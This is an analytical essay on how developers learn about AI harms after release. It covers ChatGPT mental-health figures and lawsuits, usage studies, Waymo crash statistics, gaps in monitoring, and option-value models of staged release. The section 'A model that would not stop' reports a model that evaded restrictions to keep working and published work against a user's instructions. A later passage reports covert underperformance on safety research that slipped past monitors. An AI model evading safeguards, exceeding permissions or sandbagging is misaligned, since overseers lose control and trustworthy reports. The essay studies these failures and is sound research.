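| Possible heightened emotional attachment to ChatGPT | 0.15% | 50% | 97% |

ChatGPT had about 700 million weekly users in 2025, according to *What ChatGPT Users Want*, an article about one of OpenAI's usage studies. At that size, 0.15 percent of users is more than a million people a week, and 0.07 percent is nearly half a million. Some people belong in more than one row.

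OpenAI's *Strengthening ChatGPT's responses in sensitive conversations* (2025) warns that the estimates could change materially. False alarms are a problem, as they were for OpenAI's GPT-2 detector, because wrongly flagging one ordinary user in a thousand would produce more false alarms than there are people in the whole estimate for psychosis and mania. The estimates also don't show how many people ChatGPT harmed. Many of the people counted were presumably unwell before they used it, and some may have found it helpful.

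The test scores are easier to interpret, although OpenAI chose unusually hard conversations and failures were much rarer in ordinary use. The company had released the earlier GPT-5 in August without a good measure of how the model responded to delusions. The *Addendum to GPT‑5 System Card* (2025) confirms that OpenAI was still working on better benchmarks for mental and emotional distress when the model launched. The company added emotional reliance and mental health emergencies other than suicide to the standard tests for future models only in October.

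OpenAI estimates that in real use the update reduced unsatisfactory replies by 65 percent in conversations about suicide and mental health emergencies, and by about 80 percent in those involving emotional reliance. Clinicians who compared the new model with GPT-4o found smaller reductions, of 39 to 52 percent, and agreed with one another about 71 to 77 percent of the time. This is a substantial improvement, but even a 65 percent reduction leaves about a third of the bad replies. The figures also measure only whether replies met OpenAI's standard, and a user could still get worse after a reply that did.

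The number of lawsuits has grown since then. In February 2026 a San Francisco court coordinated twelve of them, according to National Law Review's *California Superior Court Consolidates Product Liability Actions Against OpenAI* (2026). By December there were 33. The San Francisco Focal's *Lebanese Family Joins San Francisco Lawsuit Against OpenAI Over Teen's Suicide* (2026) describes a suit over the death of a 15-year-old in April 2026, more than six months after the October update. His family alleges that ChatGPT neither ended the conversation nor alerted emergency services when he expressed suicidal thoughts. OpenAI argues that ChatGPT is a service, which would protect it from the stricter rules for products.

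The state of Florida also sued OpenAI in June 2026, and eight more states filed coordinated suits on October 14. *Another Week of Lawsuits Piling Up at OpenAI* (Bernard and Hendrix, 2026) summarizes the states' allegations, which include that OpenAI rushed from one model to the next without enough safety testing and used sycophancy to make people dependent. These remain allegations, but the lawsuits may force OpenAI to disclose records it would not have published voluntarily.

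OpenAI could have foreseen much of this. By May 2025 it had researchers working on emotional reliance, but had not made their work part of its release process. In the fall of 2024, a family had also brought a similar suit against the companion chatbot maker Character.AI, according to Bloomberg Government's *OpenAI Hit With Suit From Family of Teen Who Died by Suicide* (2025). The number of people affected was harder to predict, because it depended on how many came to treat ChatGPT as a confidant.

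A smaller release could have shown part of the problem. If OpenAI's estimates are about right, a trial with 10,000 typical users would include about 15 people a week with explicit signs of suicidal planning and about seven with signs of psychosis or mania. With permission and clinical help, researchers could have read those conversations and seen how the model responded. They would have needed many months to see dependence develop, and a trial limited to adults would have missed teenagers like Adam Raine.

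OpenAI learned far too slowly here. It launched GPT-4o in May 2024, almost 17 months before the October update. It was already working on the problem when the Raines sued, but it announced many of its changes in the weeks after the suit. If families had to do part of the monitoring, OpenAI's own monitoring was not good enough.

### A model that would not stop

The strongest case for learning from use comes from a model that OpenAI had not released to the public. OpenAI had built the model to work alone for very long periods, and announced in May 2026 that the model had disproved the Erdős unit distance conjecture, a famous claim in geometry. A limited number of staff used it under monitoring and found that it sometimes got around restrictions to continue a task, where earlier models would have stopped and gone back to the user.

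The company's tests had missed this behavior. Many safeguards for AI assistants examine one action at a time, but a long series of acceptable steps can lead to a result that nobody would have approved. The model also had more chances to go wrong because it kept trying for longer.

OpenAI paused access and turned the failures into new tests. It found that its models became worse at remembering instructions during long tasks, so it trained this model to remember them better. It also built a monitor that follows the whole sequence of actions and can pause the work until a user reviews it. When researchers replayed a small set of the earlier situations, the new safeguards caught considerably more of the unwanted actions, and OpenAI judged the ones they missed to be minor. The company then restored limited access. Several weeks later, it reported no further serious evasion of the safeguards.

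Most of the trouble stayed inside OpenAI, but in one case the model posted some of its work on a public website against a user's instructions. OpenAI quickly closed the post, but other people had already seen the work and were building on it. The work was a harmless improvement in how to train a small language model, but OpenAI could not have taken back something dangerous either. Limiting who uses a model therefore does not always limit who is affected. One of the October state lawsuits, from Iowa, includes a separate claim about how OpenAI tests autonomous agents.

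OpenAI says the episode reinforced the value of iterative deployment, which is mostly fair. The danger of an AI agent exceeding its permissions was familiar, but the company could not easily have known what form it would take until it had a model this persistent. Still, the public incident happened while OpenAI was evaluating the model's research ability, which suggests that longer and more realistic safety tests could have exposed at least some of the behavior, provided the test environment was secure.

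This was already about as small as a release gets. The company did not say how many staff took part or how long the pause lasted, so outsiders can't calculate how much use it took to find the problem. But some problems evidently appear after very limited use, and a developer that can find them through use by its own staff has no reason to release the system to the public to find them.

### What usage records show

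Developers also learn from conversations in which nothing has gone wrong. After the sycophancy rollback, OpenAI said that people were using ChatGPT for deeply personal advice much more than they had a year earlier. Laboratory tests could not have measured that shift, and knowing about it should change which tests a developer runs.

OpenAI and a Harvard economist studied a random sample of 1.58 million ChatGPT messages that adults with personal accounts sent between May 2024 and July 2025. Practical guidance made up 28.3 percent, writing 28.1 percent and requests for information 21.3 percent. Relationships, feelings and personal reflections made up 1.9 percent, which the researchers called "fairly small", according to The Nightly's *ChatGPT’s most searched*.

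That description is accurate as a share of use, but it is a poor guide to risk. If each of 700 million weekly users had just one conversation a week, 1.9 percent would be about 13 million conversations. A person in crisis may ask for help with something else first, so a count by topic could miss the conversations that matter most. The study also covered only adults, so it could not have shown how ChatGPT was affecting teenagers.

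OpenAI now regularly updates its figures on how people use ChatGPT. OpenAI's *Signals individual data* (2026) covers messages from July 2024 to September 2026, sorted by topic, by whether people use ChatGPT for work, and by whether they are asking a question, requesting a task or expressing a feeling. Software removes personal details and classifies the messages, so no researcher reads them. The data leave out business accounts and OpenAI's coding product, so they probably understate technical work. According to OpenAI's *How ChatGPT adoption has expanded* (2026), people use ChatGPT more often and for a wider range of tasks over time. A test set based on last year's conversations will therefore become less representative even if the model stays the same.

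Anthropic has changed how it samples conversations for a similar reason. Its March 2026 Economic Index, a regular report on how people use Claude, drew on a million conversations from one week in February, according to PPC Land (2026). By the June edition, Anthropic was sampling conversations every day. Anthropic (2026) found that personal uses made up about 35 percent of conversations on weekdays and just under half at weekends, when more people asked for emotional support and medical information. Requests for sleep advice peaked around 5 a.m. On April 14, the day before the US tax deadline, tax questions were eight times as common as on an average day in May. A developer checking how well a model gives tax advice would have learned much less from a week in February.

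The June report also shows that the same request can involve different amounts of human oversight. When people wrote a blog post with Claude in an ordinary chat, the median conversation had 13 rounds of back-and-forth. In Claude Code, a programming tool, the median session that produced a blog post had a single human prompt. A mistake that a user would probably correct in chat could easily go uncorrected in Claude Code, so testers need to study both.

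Anthropic linked survey answers from about 9,700 Claude users to samples of their sessions. Nearly six in ten expected AI to be able to do a larger share of their work within a year. Those who delegated most to Claude were also the most optimistic about their pay and job security. They may be right, but the survey excluded infrequent users, and about 30 percent of respondents worked in computing or mathematics, compared with 4 percent of US workers. It could not show how people who had lost work to AI, or never used it, were faring.

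A more recent Anthropic study examined 207,049 sessions involving research. According to EconoTimes' *Anthropic Study Finds Claude Research Use Centers on Data Analysis* (2026), data analysis accounted for 33.7 percent of the Claude sessions, but the scientists surveyed rated generating ideas and gathering data as more important to their results. Usage records show where people find a model convenient, which may differ from where it does the most good or harm.

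Companies also choose most of the questions. Anthropic's *Enabling independent research on how people use Claude* (2026) acknowledges that the analyses companies publish often address their own questions instead of outside researchers'. In a pilot earlier in 2026, Anthropic let three outside groups design studies of Claude's use. Anthropic collected the data and gave the groups totals, instead of individual conversations, to analyze.

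## What does monitoring after release fail to see?

A developer that watches its system closely can still miss harms that are too rare to have happened yet, and harms to people it never hears from. With driverless cars, rarity is the main difficulty, because companies must report crashes and researchers know roughly how often human drivers crash. With general-purpose AI, both kinds of harm are hard to see, and the companies that sell it hold most of the evidence.

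### The rule of three

People tend to infer too much from a clean record. The earlier estimate of what a trial without failures can show used the rule of three: after *n* uses without an event, one can be 95 percent confident that its rate is below about 3/*n*. If *p* is the chance of the event in each use, the chance of a clean record is (1 − *p*)^*n*. This falls to 5 percent when *p* is about 3/*n*, because the natural logarithm of 0.05 is about −3, and it is lower still for any higher *p*.

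A chatbot that has not recommended a dangerous combination of medicines in 300,000 sessions could still do so in 1 session in 100,000. On a service with 100 million daily sessions, that would be 1,000 times a day.

The rule assumes that someone would have noticed the event if it had happened. If the developer's monitors catch only a tenth of the dangerous answers, the same clean record is consistent with 10,000 dangerous answers a day. In November 2026, OpenAI reported in *Covert underperformance on safety research tasks* that its monitors had mostly missed a model doing worse work on some safety research without saying so. The rule also assumes that the system stays the same, so a developer that updates its chatbot every few weeks loses part of its evidence with each update.

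The rule of three is not reassuring for a catastrophe that needs to happen only once. If a model has been in use for a year and nobody has carried out a mass-casualty attack with its help, the upper bound is three attacks a year, which excludes almost nothing that anyone fears. To be 95 percent confident that the risk was below 1 percent a year, the developer would need about 300 years without an attack, with the same model and the same kinds of users. Having more users would not help, because they would add sessions without an attack to the record but also add sessions in the coming year in which an attack could happen.

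### Driverless cars

Driverless cars are probably the best-measured AI systems in public use. Since 2014, California has required companies testing self-driving cars to report crashes, and since 2021 the National Highway Traffic Safety Administration has required similar reports nationally. California also grants permits in stages, beginning with tests that have a driver behind the wheel. Waymo, formerly Google's self-driving car project, opened its driverless taxi service to the public in Phoenix in 2020 and then expanded city by city.

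Kalra and Paddock (2016), in *Driving to Safety*, worked out how far such cars would have to travel to prove themselves. US roads had 1.09 deaths per 100 million miles in 2013. By the rule of three, a driverless fleet would need to cover 3 / 0.0000000109 miles, or about 275 million, without a death to show that its rate was no higher. A hundred cars driving day and night at 25 miles an hour would take about 12.5 years. Real fleets will have some deaths, and then the distances become much longer:

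| What the fleet has to show, with 95 percent confidence | Miles needed for deaths | Miles needed for reported injuries |
|---|---|---|
| Its rate is no higher than the human one, if no such event occurs | 275 million | 3.9 million |
| Its own rate, to within 20 percent | 8.8 billion | 125 million |
| Its rate is lower than the human one, if it is really 20 percent lower | 11 billion | 161 million |

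In RAND's *With Driverless Cars, How Safe Is Safe Enough?* (2016), Kalra wrote that a fleet of 10,000 cars could drive the 275 million miles in about six weeks, so "widespread deployment will be the true test". But regulators would want this evidence before they allowed 10,000 cars on the road.

A decade later, Waymo reports almost exactly that distance, 271.3 million miles without a human driver through June 2026. It estimates that its cars had 82 percent fewer injury crashes than average human drivers would have had over the same distance in the same areas, or about 180 instead of more than 1,000. That gap is far too large to be chance. There were also clearly fewer crashes that caused serious injury or death, about 3 compared with the 58 expected from human crash records.

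Waymo accepts that it has not driven far enough to judge deaths separately. At the rate that Kalra and Paddock used, human drivers would have about three deaths in 271 million miles. Even if a driverless fleet had none over that distance, this would be only weak evidence that it was safer. If it had one, its true death rate could be anywhere from less than a hundredth of the human rate to nearly twice that rate. If Waymo's cars prevent 80 percent of deaths, about 580 million miles would probably be enough to show that they are safer than the average human driver.

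In the meantime the company has relied partly on simulation. It reconstructed fatal crashes from Chandler, Arizona, and replaced one of the drivers with its own software. The software avoided every crash when it replaced the driver who had started it, and 82 percent of them when it replaced the other driver. This is a form of assessment before release, used where monitoring has too few events to count.

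The Insurance Institute for Highway Safety (IIHS), a research group funded by US insurers, reached similar results for injuries over a shorter distance. *Waymo's driverless cars crash less often than people* (2026) covers about 50 million driverless miles from 2021 to 2024, and reports 81 percent fewer injury crashes and 68 percent fewer crashes overall. The comparison took a lot of work because driverless car companies had to report even a scraped undercarriage, while human drivers leave about half of their crashes unreported. IIHS judged that a human driver would probably have told the police about only 22 percent of 736 crashes that the companies reported on public roads with the automation engaged.

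Bryan Reimer, who studies automated vehicles at MIT, points out in *Waymo says its robotaxis crash far less than humans* (Sataua, 2026) that Waymo keeps changing its cars and software, so many of its miles were driven by a system that no longer exists. Waymo answers that most of the miles are recent, and that splitting them by software version would leave too few in each group. Both points are fair, and together they suggest that a system that changes quickly may never drive enough miles in one version for anyone to determine how often it kills people.

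### Closed lanes

Waymo began offering passengers freeway trips in California in November 2025, after years of driving on freeways without them. In May 2026, several of its cars drove into construction zones. California restricted the service, and Waymo paused its freeway rides nationwide. CBS News' *Waymo recalls thousands of robotaxis after some vehicles entered freeway construction zones* reports that the company then recalled thousands of cars to correct the problem. Waymo gradually brought the rides back from late July.

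The correction did not work well enough. Sataua reports that three cars entered an active construction closure near Burlingame on November 5, and that in San Francisco another tried to get around highway patrol cars that were holding back traffic. On November 11 California's Department of Motor Vehicles added a freeway restriction to Waymo's permit and called its freeway driving an "imminent hazard to public safety". Waymo again stopped driverless freeway rides everywhere.

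Waymo soon filed two more recalls. Rivers (2026), in *Waymo Issues Two Important Safety Recalls On The Same Day*, says they cover all 4,488 of its driverless vehicles. One was for entering closed freeway lanes, and the other was for failing to stay stopped when police officers gave hand signals. Waymo was still developing a remedy for the first problem when it filed, according to The Machine Record's *Waymo filed two NHTSA software recalls covering its robotaxis*.

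Nobody could have learned of this from the 82 percent figure, because Waymo's comparison with human drivers leaves out freeways, where the company has driven too few miles, and the cars that entered the closures didn't hit anyone. Regulators found out because road crews, police and anybody with a phone can see a car in the wrong lane, whereas the only witness to a chatbot nearly causing a disaster may be the person using it. Regulators also had a permit they could restrict before someone was hurt.

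### Why general-purpose AI is harder to monitor

IIHS could compare Waymo's driving with 222 billion miles of human driving in the same places and years. General-purpose AI has no such baseline. When a friend, a website or a tired doctor gives somebody bad medical advice, nobody files a report. A developer might know that its model gives 1,000 bad medical answers a day and still not know whether its users would have done better without the model.

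Many effects are also slow, and unlike a crash they have no clear time or place. If junior doctors let an AI system suggest most of their diagnoses and gradually got worse at making their own, the hospital would see nothing wrong until the system failed, perhaps years later and after several changes of model. Vadlamani and colleagues point out that the correct answer, which an auditor needs to check the system's output, often arrives late or never. For example, a chatbot's provider seldom learns whether a tax return the chatbot helped with was accepted.

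Even good data may not settle a dispute about a released system. Vadlamani and colleagues describe the dispute over COMPAS, software that US courts have used to estimate whether a defendant will reoffend. The news organization ProPublica found that, among defendants who did not reoffend, the software had rated Black defendants high-risk more often than white ones. The developer replied that Black and white defendants with the same score were equally likely to reoffend. Both can be true when the groups have different recorded rates of reoffending. The two sides disagreed about what fairness meant, so monitoring the software for longer would not have resolved the dispute.

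Other harms happen where the provider can't see them. A fraudster can ask a chatbot for a polite letter about an overdue invoice, and the request looks like thousands of honest ones. The victim, who may never have used a chatbot, complains to a bank. The bank doesn't know that a model was involved, so the provider doesn't find out that anyone lost money. If the fraudster used one company's model to find victims and another's to write to them, each provider would see only part of the fraud.

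Providers also have less access to their business customers' data than to ordinary chats. A company that builds a product on someone else's model usually expects confidentiality, and some contracts prevent the provider from storing requests. Software can still check each of these requests as it arrives, but if the provider learns in June what a new kind of attack looks like, it can't search May's requests for it.

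Monitoring reveals even less about the use of open-weight models, which developers also cannot recall. Stein, Bernardi and Dunlop (2024) explain in *The Role of Governments in Increasing Interconnected Post-Deployment Monitoring of AI* that access to usage data depends largely on where a copy runs. A cloud company receives usage data for the copies it hosts, but when people run copies on their own machines, the data stay with thousands of separate users and nobody could easily collect them.

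A provider that can see everything still has to know what to look for. *Open Problems in Frontier AI Risk Management* (Ziosi, Plueckebaum et al., 2026) reports that most organizations do not systematically list the ways people might misuse their systems.

### Who holds the evidence

Stein and colleagues divide the information that monitoring can produce into three kinds, and different people usually hold each:

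| Kind of information | What it might include | Who is likely to have it |
|---|---|---|
| How businesses build models into products | Requests by industry and region | Companies that host the models |
| How people use each product | Its purpose, and what tools the AI can operate | Companies that make the products |
| Incidents and effects on society | Injuries, near misses, changes in employment | Affected people, employers, government statisticians |

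Monitoring after release can miss a harm when the evidence is split among different parties. Suppose a model slightly favors some names over others when it screens job applications. The company hosting it might know that recruiters send it millions of requests. Each recruiter knows whom its own software rejected, and each applicant knows only about a few rejections. One biased recruiter would be a local problem, but if hundreds use the same model, the same people could be turned down everywhere. To discover that, somebody would need to combine what the company, the recruiters and the applicants know.

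The usage reports that OpenAI and Anthropic published in 2025 and 2026 mostly show what people do with the companies' products. They don't show how many people a model has harmed, or what would have happened to those people without it.

Outsiders can do little to fill the gap. According to Vadlamani and colleagues, external researchers can usually only send prompts to a system and examine its replies, while a company's staff can inspect its training data and internal workings. They add that competition is making companies more secretive. Outsiders sometimes notice problems that internal teams miss, because they see the system in real settings, but they can't tell from a handful of bad replies how common the problem is.

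The developer therefore largely decides which harms become public. It has reasons to delay publishing bad news, including the risk of lawsuits and of losing customers. It also has better reasons for secrecy, since conversations contain private information and a detailed account of a successful attack could teach other attackers.

### Proposals for seeing more

Incident reporting is the most common proposal, and it has a decent record in other fields. Stein and colleagues credit accident investigation boards with sharply reducing transport deaths, though only in high-income countries, and note that reporting in healthcare works best when each report leads to a standard corrective action. Volunteers already run databases of AI incidents, but they collect cases from public sources and so miss incidents that aren't publicized. Stein and colleagues suggest that governments require companies to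 report major incidents, and perhaps appoint an ombudsman to take complaints from the public.

People can report a harm only if they suspect that AI was involved, and a rejected job applicant may have no reason to suspect it. A count of incidents is also hard to interpret without knowing how much people used the AI. For example, every driverless car company must report its crashes, but only Waymo volunteers its driverless mileage, so the Insurance Institute for Highway Safety could not calculate crash rates for the others. The institute's president, David Harkey, said the present system "isn't good enough to allow continuous monitoring of a large-scale expansion".

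Governments could ask AI companies for the missing totals. Stein and colleagues propose that companies supply figures such as the number of requests from each industry and region. Britain's statistics office already receives combined data from payment companies, and a 2017 law lets it compel businesses to answer surveys. AI companies may object that rivals could learn from the totals where the unserved customers are. The totals would also be coarse, so officials who saw a sudden rise in requests from hospitals would know where to investigate but would still have to find out whether any patients came to harm. If reporting is voluntary, the companies with the most to hide can report less.

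Developers could also go further than Anthropic's pilot and give independent researchers the usage records themselves, with personal details removed or with users' consent. But somebody has to pay for the work, and Stein and colleagues warn that industry-funded monitoring can be poor unless the incentives are right. People who agree to share their conversations may also differ from those who don't, particularly if the researchers are looking for crime or distress.

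Some proposals would make AI activity easier to trace. Developers could add hidden marks to a model's output, or have AI agents identify themselves to the businesses and people they deal with. A bank could then at least record that an agent had opened an account. But these measures depend on cooperation, and someone who runs a modified open-weight model can leave out the marks and identifiers.

Vadlamani and colleagues want auditors to treat monitoring as a statistical problem, by defining a property the system must have and continually estimating the risk that it no longer has it. One model for such a definition is the four-fifths rule in US employment guidelines, under which a hiring process is suspect if one group's selection rate is below 80 percent of the highest group's. If a screening tool passes 50 percent of men and 35 percent of women, the ratio is 70 percent and the tool fails.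 Safety has few definitions this clear, and many researchers still assume they will know unsafe behavior when they see it.

Repeated checking also creates false alarms. If a developer tests one unchanged behavior every week and accepts a 5 percent risk of a false alarm each time, it has a 93 percent chance of at least one false alarm in a year (1 − 0.95^52). It can set a stricter standard, but then it will take longer to notice a real change. A developer that tracks hundreds of behaviors has to make this trade-off for each of them.

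For the rarest and worst harms, the most promising approach is probably to count near misses, as California did when it restricted Waymo before any of the cars had hit a road worker. Near misses are far more common than disasters, so investigators can study them before a disaster happens. They are most useful when people understand how they could lead to harm, such as how a car in a closed lane might kill someone. By contrast, an AI developer can count the users who get past its safeguards and obtain dangerous biological advice, but it has little basis for estimating how many of them could turn the advice into a weapon, or would try.

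## When is it worth waiting instead of learning by use?

Waiting makes most sense when a developer can learn about a system without releasing it and a release could do irreversible harm. If the harm can be discovered only through real use, the developer learns nothing about it by waiting, and releasing the system can be worthwhile even if the early harm is likely to outweigh the benefits. Economists developed this reasoning for highways and wilderness in the 1970s and 1980s. Since 2023 several have applied it to AI and reached opposite recommendations, mainly because they made different assumptions about how people learn about a system.

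### Option value

Planners of a ring road around Paris had to decide whether to route it through public forest. They could leave the forest standing and still build the road later, but once they cut it down, nobody could restore it for generations. *Investment decisions under uncertainty* (Henry, 1974) used this choice to study irreversible decisions made under uncertainty. *Environmental Preservation, Uncertainty, and Irreversibility* (Arrow and Fisher, 1974) analyzed the similar choice between developing land and preserving it.

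Suppose a road through a forest would bring a gain of 2 in its first decade. Its value after that depends on how much people turn out to want the forest. Counting the loss of the trees, it is equally likely to be 30 or −20, an average of 5. Building now is therefore worth 2 + 5 = 7. To a planner who treats the average as certain, building in ten years seems to be worth only 5, so the planner will start at once.

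But if people will know in ten years how much they value the forest, the planner can wait and build only in the good case. That is worth 0.5 × 30 = 15, so waiting is better by 8. The planner mistakenly valued waiting at 5 instead of 15. The difference of 10 is the option value, the gain from keeping a choice open until more is known.

Fisher (1997), in *Investment Under Uncertainty and Option Value in Environmental Economics*, writes option value roughly as E[max(*B*, *P*)] − max(E[*B*], E[*P*]), where *B* is the later value of building, *P* is the later value of preserving and E is the average over possible outcomes. The first term is the value of choosing after learning the truth, and the second is the value of choosing now based on averages. The difference is never negative, because a planner can always ignore new information. Option value also doesn't depend on disliking risk. Henry showed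 that even planners who care only about averages will make too many irreversible decisions if they replace uncertain quantities with their expected values.

The benefits of acting now can outweigh the option value of waiting. If the road's first decade were worth 12 instead of 2, building now would be worth 17, and the planner should build despite the risk to the forest. Arrow and Fisher accepted this, and treated irreversibility as reducing the benefit of acting. Planners then weigh the reduced benefit against the costs as usual.

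The OECD lists three conditions for this kind of option value: uncertainty, irreversibility and a chance to learn more. An AI developer that postpones a release by six months gains no option value if nobody studies the system in the meantime.

Sunstein (2018), in *Irreparability as Irreversibility*, sees an implicit understanding of option value in NEPA's emphasis on irreversibility.

### Where the knowledge comes from

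Arrow and Fisher assumed that information about the land would arrive with time, whether or not anyone developed it. Other economists objected in 1984 that developing land is sometimes the only way to get the information. Fisher and Hanemann (1985) agreed in *Quasi-Option Value* that this changes Arrow and Fisher's conclusion. They called the first case independent learning and the second dependent learning.

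Their example of dependent learning was exploring for oil off the coast of California. Nobody could be sure that the rocks held enough oil to sell until a company drilled exploratory wells. Independent learning is more like studying wild plants for medicines, which botanists can do while the plants are still growing and would learn nothing about by clearing the land.

Irreversibility strengthens the case for waiting when learning is independent of development. But if learning depends on development, waiting produces no information, so the chance to learn is a reason to go ahead with at least some development. Fisher and Hanemann thought this was obvious, but they considered independent learning more common in environmental decisions, because the main uncertainty was usually about damage, which scientists could study separately. They also asked how much development is needed to obtain the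 information. For example, drilling a few test wells may reveal nearly as much as developing a whole oil field.

Laboratory tests can measure a model's hacking ability, but developers have to learn about its effect on hiring from use. Developers can also replace some learning from use with tests before release, as OpenAI did with deployment simulation.

### A two-period example

Suppose deploying an AI system earns 10 in each of two periods, but there is a 10 percent chance that the system is harmful and also does 120 of harm to society in each period. Deployment in the first period is then worth 10 − 0.1 × 120 = −2 to society on average, so releasing the system for that period alone would not be worthwhile.

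Now suppose that one period of use reveals whether the system is safe, and that withdrawing it ends the harm. In the second period the developer keeps the system running only if it is safe, so that period has an expected value of 0.9 × 10 = 9. The release has an overall expected value of −2 + 9 = 7, so it makes sense to accept an expected loss of 2 in the first period to learn whether the system is safe.

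If the harm continues after withdrawal, the same knowledge is useless. The developer may as well leave the system running, since it still earns 10 and withdrawing it would prevent nothing. The second period is then worth −2 again, and the release is worth −4. Not releasing is worth 0, so it is better.

The developer could instead spend the first period on a study that reveals, with probability *q*, whether the system is safe. If the study succeeds, the developer releases the system only if it is safe, which is worth 9 on average. If the study fails, a release in the second period would still lose 2 on average, so the developer does nothing. Waiting is therefore worth 9*q*, which is better than a reversible release when *q* is more than 7/9, or about 0.78.

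Adding more periods changes this threshold only slightly, to about 0.82, because a developer whose study fails can still release the system one period later. A good test of hacking ability might well pass this threshold, but a laboratory study of how the system will affect hiring almost certainly would not. If the hiring study had a 5 percent chance of success, waiting for it would be worth only 0.45.

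When the harm is irreversible, waiting for any study with a chance of success is better than releasing. But reversibility alone doesn't make a release worthwhile. If the harm were 200 a period instead of 120, a reversible release would be worth 10 − 20 + 9 = −1, because too much damage would happen before anyone withdrew the system. With the harm at 120, the release would again be worth −4 if nobody noticed the harm until the end of the second period, even if withdrawing the system would have stopped it at once. A harm that takes years to notice, as some drug risks do, is in practice partly irreversible.

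### Starting with 5 percent of users

Staged release seems to offer a way out. Suppose the developer gives the system to 5 percent of users in the first period, and this is enough to reveal the truth. The result depends on how the harm spreads:

| If the system is harmful | Release to everyone | Start with 5 percent | Never release |
|---|---|---|---|
| Withdrawal ends the harm | 7 | 8.9 | 0 |
| The harm persists, in proportion to the number of people exposed | −4 | 8.35 | 0 |
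| Any release causes all of the harm, and it persists | −4 | −13.5 | 0 |

In the first row, the developer loses only 5 percent of 2, or 0.1, in the small stage and still gains 9 from knowing the truth. In the second row, there is a 10 percent chance of having to live with the harm to that 5 percent, which subtracts another 0.1 × 0.05 × (120 − 10) = 0.55. The total loss is still small compared with the value of knowing the truth.

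In the last row, the first stage brings a benefit of only 0.5 but carries the whole expected harm of 12, so it is worth −11.5. By the second period any harm has already happened, so the developer releases the system to everyone, at an average loss of 2. Starting small is even worse than releasing to everyone at once, because it gives up most of the benefits without preventing any harm. Staging protects people only when the harm grows with exposure. A chatbot that gives bad advice probably does more damage the more users it has, but a single user with a sufficiently dangerous pathogen might be enough to start a pandemic.

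The two good results for staging also depend on the generous assumption that releasing a system to 5 percent of users is certain to reveal whether it is harmful. Suppose instead that a harmful system has only a 5 percent chance of being caught at that stage. If nothing goes wrong, the developer should lower its estimate of the probability of harm only from 10 percent to about 9.5 percent. A full release would still lose money on average, so the developer would have to stop there, having lost 0.1. The first stage would have to reach more than 22 percent of users to be worthwhile under this assumption, even if withdrawing the system ended the harm.

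Which assumption is closer to the truth depends on the problem. Very limited use exposed the evasions of OpenAI's long-running model, but extremely rare failures are closer to the second case. A trial can also mislead, as OpenAI's trial of the sycophantic version of GPT-4o did.

### Models that favor slow adoption

In *Regulating Transformative Technologies*, Acemoglu and Lensman (2024) imagine an economy in which each industry can switch from an old technology to a new one that improves faster. The new technology may turn out to have disastrous uses. If it does, some industries will be unable to switch back, and the more capable the technology has become, the greater the damage will be.

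In their numerical example, the chance of a disaster is 20 percent. They doubled the median estimate of existential risk from a survey of AI experts to include less severe misuse. If a disaster is coming, it takes 20 years on average to arrive, and half of the industries using the technology can't abandon it afterward. Each year without a disaster lowers the chance that one is still to come, and after 20 such years it has fallen to about 8 percent.

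The best policy is to begin with the industries where a disaster would do the least damage and spread to the others as confidence grows. If the new technology improves by 2.6 percent a year and the old one by 2 percent, full adoption takes about 40 years. If the new one improves by 3.8 percent, full adoption takes almost 60 years. Faster progress slows adoption partly because a disaster would do more damage, and partly because the distant future becomes so valuable that a few years' delay matters little by comparison. Acemoglu and Lensman find that faster progress should instead speed up adoption when the possible damage is small relative to the benefits.

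The most important assumption is that people learn at the same rate however many industries use the technology. The paper's defense is that people can gradually recognize many kinds of misuse without widespread adoption. That is plausible for cyberattacks but less so for one of the paper's examples, harm to students' learning from chatbots in schools.

The example also assumes that the new technology starts out no better than the old one. This slows adoption considerably, because society loses nothing by waiting at first. The paper's formula implies that no industry should adopt the technology for about the first 18 years in the slower-growing case. If AI is already much better than the alternatives, 40 years is not a good estimate of how long to wait. Acemoglu and Lensman advise caution about their conclusions and leave small-scale experiments to future work.

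Their argument about companies' incentives is stronger. A company that bears only part of the damage will adopt too early, and the industries where AI is most profitable may not be the safest places to start. Their remedies include taxes on use and a regulatory sandbox, which in their model lets low-risk industries adopt freely while the others wait. Guerreiro, Rebelo and Teles also find in *Regulating Artificial Intelligence* (2023) that an unregulated market is unlikely to deal with the risks in the best way for society.

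### A model that favors faster adoption

Gans (2024), in *How Learning About Harms Impacts the Optimal Rate of Artificial Intelligence Adoption*, assumes instead that harm can become apparent only where people use AI, and that the chance of noticing it rises in proportion to use. Economic Policy's *Learning about potential harms from artificial intelligence* lists misinformation, disruption to education and the replacement of workers as harms that are hard to assess without real deployment.

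Gans compares this with what he calls lab learning, in which research reveals harm at the same rate whether or not anyone has adopted the technology. For each case, he asks whether the chance to learn should make society adopt AI faster or slower in the first period than if it could learn nothing:

| | Adoption is reversible | Adoption is irreversible |
|---|---|---|
| Only use reveals harm | Faster | Slower for optimists, faster for some pessimists |
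| Research reveals harm without use | No change | Slower for optimists, no change for pessimists |

The chance to learn gives an optimist, who already expects AI's benefits to exceed its harm and would otherwise adopt it fully, a reason to limit adoption in case AI turns out worse than expected. It also gives a pessimist, who would otherwise adopt nothing, a reason to try a little.

In the two-period example, the pessimist's best choice can depend on a difference of one percentage point in the probability of harm. Gans assumes that harm persists in proportion to exposure and that the chance of noticing it is proportional to use. Under these assumptions, if there is a 10 percent chance that the system is harmful, a first release of any size loses something on average, so it is best not to release. If the chance is 9 percent, a release to everyone would still lose 0.8 in the first period, but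 releasing to about 46 percent of users would be worth about 1.3 over both periods, because noticing no harm in the first period would justify a full release in the second. These figures are calculated directly from Gans's assumptions because some formulas in the 2024 draft contain algebraic errors. Nobody can estimate the probability of a new kind of harm to within one percentage point, so the model can't settle a close case.

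Gans accepts that research works well for many products, such as medicines and buildings, and thinks that improving research could be the cheapest way to learn. But he doubts that a laboratory can show how people will change their behavior once AI is widespread. A social media algorithm may look harmless in a short test but have broad effects when millions of people use it.

He also finds that preparing for harm can partly replace learning about it. If society invests in cybersecurity, retraining or trusted sources of information, AI does less damage when something goes wrong, so releasing it early to learn about its harms is less useful. Preparation therefore weakens the argument for releasing AI quickly when adoption is reversible, but it also makes a release less dangerous.

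### When the company knows more than the regulator

Acemoglu and Lensman assume that everyone learns the same things at the same time. In practice, the developer usually knows more than the regulator. Koh and Sanguanmoo (2024), in *Robust Technology Regulation*, ask what a regulator should do when it doesn't know what the developer will learn, how fast, or whether the developer can learn anything. They look for the policy that gives the best result in the worst case.

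They propose that the company pay a fixed fee to take part, then develop the technology without further tax until it reaches a hard limit, where it must stop. Below the limit, the company is free to respond to bad news. Since the company is keener on the technology than society is, any news that worries it enough to stop would worry the regulator too.

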